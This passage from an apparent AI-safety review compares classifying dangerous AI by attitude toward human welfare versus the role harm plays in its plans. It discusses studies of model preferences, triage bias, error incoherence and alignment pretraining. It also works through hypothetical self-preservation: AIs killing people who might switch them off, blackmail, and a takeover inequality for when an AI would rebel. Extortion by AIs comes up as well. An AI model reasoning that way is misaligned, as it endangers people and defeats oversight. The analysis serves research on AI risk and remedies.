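The largest models chose consistently. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. But a model can rank things consistently without having the preferences that the ranking suggests. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for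 every pair.

Many other models also avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances, and they gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked about their preferences directly. This doesn't prove that the models value everyone equally, because developers train models to sound impartial, and a prejudiced person might also tick "no preference". Still, a forced choice cannot distinguish a strong preference from one just large enough to break a tie. Mazeika and colleagues' question also doesn't state that the people in the other option will die, so a model might be choosing the better news rather than deciding whom to save.

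The preference reading is concerned with what the models would give up. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that the models chose consistently between outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate Chinese, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and sometimes one it had ranked low.

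Judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. The stakes could also affect their writing, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not motivate the models as desires would. They did not test the latest frontier models, and effort on an essay only indirectly indicates how a model would allocate ambulances.

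Evidence from tasks that resemble real decisions is more worrying. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients. Changing the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-V3.1's rating in 12% of cases, and the woman got the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Another model had a slight bias in the other direction. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models' decisions varied with nationality and religion in otherwise identical cases. But a model that has learned a false association about symptoms can treat patients unequally without caring less about any of them.

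Unequal treatment can also have a reasonable explanation. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models suggest different compensation for an hour's delay in different countries, and that wages and living costs justify some of the variation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses forced choices to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its questions about countries cover whose influence the models would welcome and whom they trust, so its country rankings don't measure how the models value lives.

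A classification needs room for a system that gives some people more weight than others, whether or not current models do. Labelling each harm separately makes room for one, because an observer would record the system's attitude to the people affected by that harm, and the northerners and the southerners could get different labels. There would still be no category for a system that gives people positive weight, but too little.

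### Harm without a single agent behind it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

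If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose to those that don't. People will then earn less and have less influence over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to push for laws that favour automation. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but decide less and less, while in the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs.

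No AI in this story has to wish anyone ill, and each might serve its own users faithfully, so the attitude scheme has no single agent to classify. One could treat the whole economy as an agent with a welfare weight of zero, like the factory manager that looks after its workers only for the sake of output. The comparison explains why the economy might stop treating people well once it no longer needs them. But an economy contains companies with conflicting plans, and nobody can offer it a trade-off to find out what it prefers.

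The role scheme gives a more useful answer. Most companies would automate even if nobody lost influence as a result, so the loss is a by-product. This by-product is unusual because no single plan causes it. If one company stopped, its competitors would produce much the same outcome. Some of the harm is also a means, as when a company lobbies to stop voters from blocking automation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one, and observes that such accounts assume technology will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. One reason to question that assumption is that AI companies need customers too. But the classification problem remains even if the scenario is unlikely, because many separate decisions can also cause smaller harms, such as a town losing most of its jobs.

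A "no attitude" class would stop people from looking for a hostile or indifferent mind behind gradual loss of control as a whole. They could keep the role label and add that the harm came from many agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does something similar, labelling this risk "unintentional" and "multi-agent". However, three of its other labels for the risk are just "variable", which is not very informative.

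### Failure through incoherence

A system can also cause harm without pursuing any stable goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how often AI errors are of this kind. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

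Suppose a robot has to stop at a line. If it always stops 3 metres late, its squared error is 9, all from bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it stops 3 metres early half the time and 3 metres late the other half, its bias is 0 and its error-incoherence is 1. If it stops 1 metre late half the time and 5 metres late the other half, its bias² is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

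Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, despite being about as accurate.

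Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

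Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't average actions it can't undo. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The results support that forecast only weakly. Error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a system becomes safer. If bias² falls from 50 to 2 and variance falls from 50 to 8, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training goals suited those tasks. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model toward a badly chosen goal. The models they tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

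Inconsistent results don't prove that a system has no consistent attitude, either. A malicious archer with shaky hands misses in a different direction each time. To find out whether a system has an attitude, researchers would need to test repeatedly how it trades people's welfare against other things. If it gave welfare a positive weight in some runs and a negative weight in others, and nothing about the situation explained the difference, it would have no attitude to classify. An indifferent system, by contrast, reliably ignores people's welfare.

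Both schemes fail for a system that changes its plan even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a programming agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 30 for no discernible purpose. The deletion is neither an end nor a means, and there may be no plan of which it is a by-product. The role tests don't help, because they depend on whether an agent would keep its plan if the facts were different. A "no attitude" class works for such a system, as long as the role can also be "none".

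### Obedient systems and the people who use them

When an AI follows orders, a disaster it causes may result from someone else's goal. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) discusses three common categories of AI disaster. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it but its makers didn't. In an accident, it happened through error and nobody in power wanted it.

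Grace's example fits misalignment, misuse and accident. Bob is considering buying an AI that plans business strategy. It will make his business thrive, but he suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, as do many others, and the AIs eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. The AIs' strange values won, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly chose this future over one in which his business did less well, which suggests misuse, and the legislators who left the decision to him may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that it may not make sense to trace such an outcome to one party's values, because it required both Bob's choice and the AIs' goals.

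The attitude scheme correctly classifies Bob's AI as indifferent, but it leaves out Bob, who is not malicious and simply gives very little weight to people in the distant future. Under the role scheme, their loss is a by-product of both his plan and the AI's.

The role of a harm can also differ between an AI and the person giving it orders. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to carry out orders, and a sadist orders it to make a town's residents suffer. The suffering is an end for the sadist but a means for the AI. Now suppose a careless manager tells the same AI to keep a factory open no matter what, and it kills an inspector who was about to close the factory. The death is a means for the AI but an unforeseen by-product of the manager's plan. In both cases, the AI's labels are indifference and means, although the sadist wanted the harm and the manager never thought of it.

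Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) contrasts machines that obey too well with machines that rebel. In its reading, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew to protect its mission, while Skynet in the *Terminator* films attacks people to protect itself. It argues that the distinction matters little, because misaligned optimisation drives both. The two schemes agree with this in that each gives both machines the same label, indifference when sorting by attitude and means when sorting by the role of harm. But these labels leave out the fact that people gave HAL its mission, which anyone asking whose decisions led to the deaths would need to know.

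One fix is to label each harm once for every agent whose plan contributed to it. For Bob's AI, the labels would record what Bob valued and what the AI valued, without forcing a choice between misuse and misalignment. They would not settle how much blame Bob and the AI each deserve.

### Attitudes that change

A system that gains power can seem to change its attitude when only its options have changed. Suppose the conservationist values an unedited person at 10 units and an edited one at 12, but the work of editing someone subtracts 5. It leaves people alone and looks benevolent. If better technology reduces the subtraction to 1, it edits everyone. Its goal was the same throughout, so its label stays the same under the preference reading. An observer who called it benevolent at first was mistaken about its preferences, but the scheme did not fail.

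Context can change the preferences themselves, as an evil persona did in Gemma-3-27B. Much more ordinary contexts can do this too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five contexts, including writing a news article or a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially between contexts, and the paper describes them as a "context-indexed family of stances".

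Khan and colleagues asked models to play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and compare job application letters written in different cultural styles. They chose roles that should not affect judgments of a letter's quality, but the ratings changed significantly with the role on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested.

A system's values might also change as it thinks about them. Habryka, for example, suspects that an AI would eventually abandon concepts such as "existing agents". There is a little evidence against this, as Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. But this finding came from the same forced choices as the exchange rates, and a system's values could change through reflection without the system ever choosing to change them.

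The role scheme handles all this well, because it assigns a role to one harm in one plan at one time. The attitude scheme can handle it only if its labels include the conditions under which they hold. In the welfare-weight model, this means replacing the fixed number a with a function a(c), where c is the context, the persona and the stage of the system's reflection. A full description of that function would classify the system perfectly, but researchers can test only a few contexts, and the most dangerous ones may not have arisen yet.

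### What the repairs cost

A "no attitude" class adds only one category, but it groups incoherent systems, which are agents without stable preferences, with harmful economies, which may contain thousands of agents with stable preferences. The class also needs a threshold for how inconsistent a system must be to count as incoherent, because every real system is inconsistent to some degree.

People might also put a system in this class too early. The system that cares more about northerners than southerners would look erratic to anyone whose records didn't show where its victims lived. Researchers should check whether the victims and the context explain a system's behavior before concluding that it has no attitude.

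Asking what a goal is about could double the number of combinations from 9 to 18, but it adds only three, because malicious and benevolent goals are about people by definition and only the indifferent systems need dividing. This small addition is worth making to separate a collector from a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't help classify the other five kinds of case.

Labelling each harm instead of each system adds no categories. It handles unequal weights, misuse and changing attitudes, and it leaves the role scheme almost unchanged. But it requires more labels, and an incident with three agents and five harms could need 15 pairs of them.

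Separate labels also make a system's behaviour somewhat harder to predict. Knowing its attitude helps observers anticipate harms that have not happened yet, whereas a list of past harms may not show what the system will do next. Observers can recover part of this predictive power by stating how far each attitude extends, for example "indifferent to southerners in every context tested", and by merging labels that agree.

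## What each scheme says about severity and remedy

A label for a dangerous AI is useful if it helps people predict how bad the outcome will be or shows them how to prevent it. The attitude scheme suggests a simple ranking of severity, from worst to least bad: a malicious AI would torment people, an indifferent one would kill them, and one with misguided benevolence would keep them alive in a world they wouldn't have chosen. The role scheme suggests no ranking, since a death is just as bad for the victim whether it was a means or a by-product.

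### Outcomes worse than extinction

In the ranking, torment is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defend this by analogy with individual lives. Some seriously ill people choose euthanasia, which suggests that they consider their condition worse than death, and a whole civilisation could end up in such a condition. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. If future minds filled many galaxies, an outcome could meet this definition even if only a small fraction of them lived in misery.

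The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* supports ranking malice above indifference in severity. It states a preference for indifferent misaligned AIs over actively malicious ones, because powerful systems with traits such as sadism or spite could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

However, an indifferent AI might cause suffering as well as death. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build worker robots or software agents that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study them and then delete them. An AI with a welfare weight of zero would have no reason of its own to avoid any of this. These scenarios depend on whether artificial minds can suffer, which is uncertain. If suffering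 requires a particular kind of self-model, few of the AI's workers might be able to suffer.

A benevolent AI could also cause suffering on this scale. If its makers taught it to care only about humans, it might treat them very well and still use suffering minds as workers. The attitude scheme would not reveal this danger, because W measures only human welfare. Even an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible for every kind of mind might accept some suffering to save time. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. On that estimate, delaying colonisation by a day to design workers that don't suffer would lose about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ potential lives.

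A ranking by severity also leaves out probability. Suppose a malicious AI has a 0.1% chance of arising and would cause 1,000 units of suffering, while an indifferent AI has a 30% chance and would cause 10 units through its workers and simulations. The expected suffering is 1 unit from the malicious AI and 3 from the indifferent one, so indifference would deserve more attention even though malice would be a hundred times worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

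### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering risks by how they come about. In incidental risks, an efficient way of achieving a goal causes a lot of suffering, though nobody intends it. In agential risks, someone wants to cause harm. Natural risks involve no powerful agent. These classes resemble those in the role scheme but divide the cases differently, as the table shows.

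| Example | Baumann's class | Role of the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Farm animals live in misery because that makes meat cheaper | Incidental | By-product |
| An AI makes simulated people suffer to learn how they react | Incidental | Means |
| An AI torments minds to make an opponent give in | Agential | Means |
| A ruler torments members of a hated group | Agential | End |
| Wild animals suffer on a planet nobody has visited | Natural | None |

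Suffering used as a means falls into two classes, which can differ in severity. An AI that experiments on simulated people can stop when it has learned enough. But a threat can work better the more terrible it is, so an AI making threats may have reason to cause as much suffering as a sadist would. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also classes suffering from conflict between AIs as agential, even if none of the AIs values harm for its own sake.

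Asking whether the agent would gain by making the suffering worse therefore helps predict severity. The agent would gain in the cases of the threat and the hateful ruler, but not in those of the farm and the experiment. Neither the attitude scheme nor the role scheme includes this question directly. The answer doesn't fully determine severity, because incidental suffering can still be enormous if the plan is big enough.

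### Is a near miss worse than a wide miss?

A different objection applies to the bottom of the simple ranking. According to the near-miss argument, an AI almost aligned with human values could be worse than one that ignores people. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to fill the universe with minds like ours, but an AI that cares about such minds might create vast numbers of them and get something important wrong.

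An essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In the first, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, but an error makes it maximise −V, much as the 2019 bug made GPT-2 optimise for the lowest ratings. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. The first AI is malicious and the second has misguided benevolence, which is the mildest of the three attitudes in the simple ranking.

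Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could contain. Let M be the most suffering possible and p the chance that an attempt to make an AI oppose suffering produces a reversed AI instead. Success removes at most 10⁻⁶M, while a reversal adds almost M, so the attempt does more harm than good on average if

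p > 10⁻⁶

The same reasoning hardly applies to a goal like making paperclips. Most futures contain very few paperclips anyway, so an AI that minimised them would make little difference.

On this view, alignment research could make near misses more likely. They would be very unlikely with no research, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and perfect research would prevent them entirely. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on how much people have already done.

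Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall, and some of the objections to that idea are his own. An AI that creates unhappy minds by mistake might understand enough about human values to avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in agony if that were useful. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create fewer minds that can suffer. And sign errors are among the easier mistakes to guard against. Developers can use error-correcting memory, or have independent teams each specify the AI's goal and compare the results.

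The calculation also depends on whether p is above or below one in a million, which nobody knows. The near-miss argument is therefore a weak reason to prefer an AI that ignores people, but a better reason to doubt that outcomes improve steadily as an AI's values get closer to human ones. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly denies that an AI would produce a mostly acceptable future just because it was "mostly aligned", though it accepts that a careful designer could in principle build in some tolerance for error.

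### Remedies for means and by-products

If an AI harms people only to get something else, they may be able to remove its reason for doing so by giving it what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. For example, if an AI wants high scores for its work, developers could award them after each task without letting those scores affect the model that people use. The essay compares this to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, so a stable society makes sure people can eat without stealing.

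Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the AI and getting caught is worth 0. Developers promise it something worth 0.99, and the AI has confidence q that they will keep their word. If p is its chance of successfully taking over to get the best outcome for itself, it prefers to rebel only when

p > 0.99q

With q at 0.9, the AI would need a better than 89% chance of success. The main difficulty is that it may also want things that developers can't easily provide. If 90% of its motivation is for high scores and 10% is for long-term power, giving it high scores leaves the desire for power to drive its behavior, although it would still risk losing those scores if it were caught. Redwood Research also lists a desire to cause direct harm among the preferences that are hard to satisfy, so the remedy doesn't suit an AI that wants harm for its own sake.

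When harm is a by-product, changing the AI's incentives may be enough to prevent it. In the factory example, an indifferent AI skips the waste filter because doing so raises its output from 9 units to 10, and the pollution takes 5 units from human welfare. If developers subtract λ from its score for each unit of harm, skipping the filter scores 10 − 5λ and using it scores 9, so the AI uses the filter whenever λ is above 0.2. Developers could also reduce the output lost by using the filter. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by West that people who support factory farming are "not evil, just lazy", so meat grown from cells could end the practice if it became cheaper.

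A penalty works only for effects that somebody measures. A penalty on changes to the outside world, such as polluted rivers, would miss suffering in simulations on the AI's own computers. Broadening it to cover every change would penalize harmless ones too, and might stop the AI from doing anything useful.

### Remedies for misguided care and malice

In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that an AI with a faulty idea of people's good is much less dangerous if it lets them stop or correct it. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. An AI that people trusted to run the future without correction would therefore need almost perfect values. An AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize control can be safe with less accurate values,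 because its safety depends mainly on which actions it rejects. Similarly, a program that sorts pictures of cats can be reliable without agreeing with people about every picture.

The AI has to keep accepting correction in situations unlike its training, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than people. Deferring to whoever gives the orders also doesn't protect everyone else. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen to accept human authority made it authorise more harmful acts. Respect for consent has to include the people an action will affect.

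One proposed remedy for malice is to change a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, and 9% for a model trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. On questions from sources for which Tice and colleagues had written no such documents, the three rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

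Adding good examples therefore worked better than removing bad ones. But Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI and left other descriptions of cruelty in place. The misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, also tended to be useful for many goals, so an indifferent AI might choose them too. The experiment is better evidence that early training shapes a model's behaviour than that filtering prevents malice. Filtering individual documents is also limited because a model can infer a bad character from examples that each look harmless, as Qureshi describes in a summary of an interview with AI researcher Owain Evans.

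One way to guard against a reversed goal might be to keep some knowledge out of the AI. Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not lead it to anything people consider worse than death. This is difficult with language models because they learn from human writing what people dread.

It also conflicts with an obvious remedy for misguided benevolence. If an AI has left out something people value, such as novelty, its makers will want to add it, but each addition gives a reversed AI more information about how to make people miserable. Deference eases this conflict, since an AI that lets people make the important decisions doesn't need a complete account of what is good for them.

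### When the schemes recommend different things

Suppose the AI in the factory has a welfare weight of −0.05 and skips the filter mainly to raise production. The by-product remedy still works on this choice, but the penalty must exceed 0.25 per unit of harm instead of 0.2 to offset the AI's malice. Under the attitude scheme, the remedy is to take the AI out of service. That is better if people know the AI is malicious, because the AI would look for harms that the penalty doesn't cover. If they know only that it skipped the filter, they can't tell malice from indifference, so a penalty is a sensible first step while they investigate.

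The schemes also lead to different remedies for the paperclip system that kills farmers who might switch it off. Under the role scheme, the deaths are a means, so the remedy is to remove the motive, perhaps by promising to let the system make some paperclips if it accepts being switched off. The remedy under the attitude scheme is to make the system care about the farmers. Bargaining has the advantage that researchers can test something like it now. In Gomez's version of the blackmail scenario, for instance, offering an independent review nearly eliminated blackmail.

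But a bargain fails once the system is almost certain that it could take over, as the inequality for p shows. A positive weight on the farmers' welfare would still influence the system's choice, though people disagree about how large the weight would have to be, and nobody knows how to give a system one reliably. The role scheme's advice is more practical for systems that people can still control, but only the attitude scheme's advice would help with a system powerful enough to ignore them.

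Extortion is harder for both schemes to handle. An AI that torments minds to make an opponent give in is using harm as a means, but giving in would encourage more threats. Making AIs care about suffering would remove some of the extortionists but make the AIs that care better targets for the rest. Sotala and Gloor warn of this in discussing backup goals, which an AI would switch to if its main goal failed a safety check. If the backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to control the AI. DiGiovanni favours research into why powerful AIs might fail to reach agreements with each other, since even AIs with no wish to hurt anyone could end up carrying out their threats.
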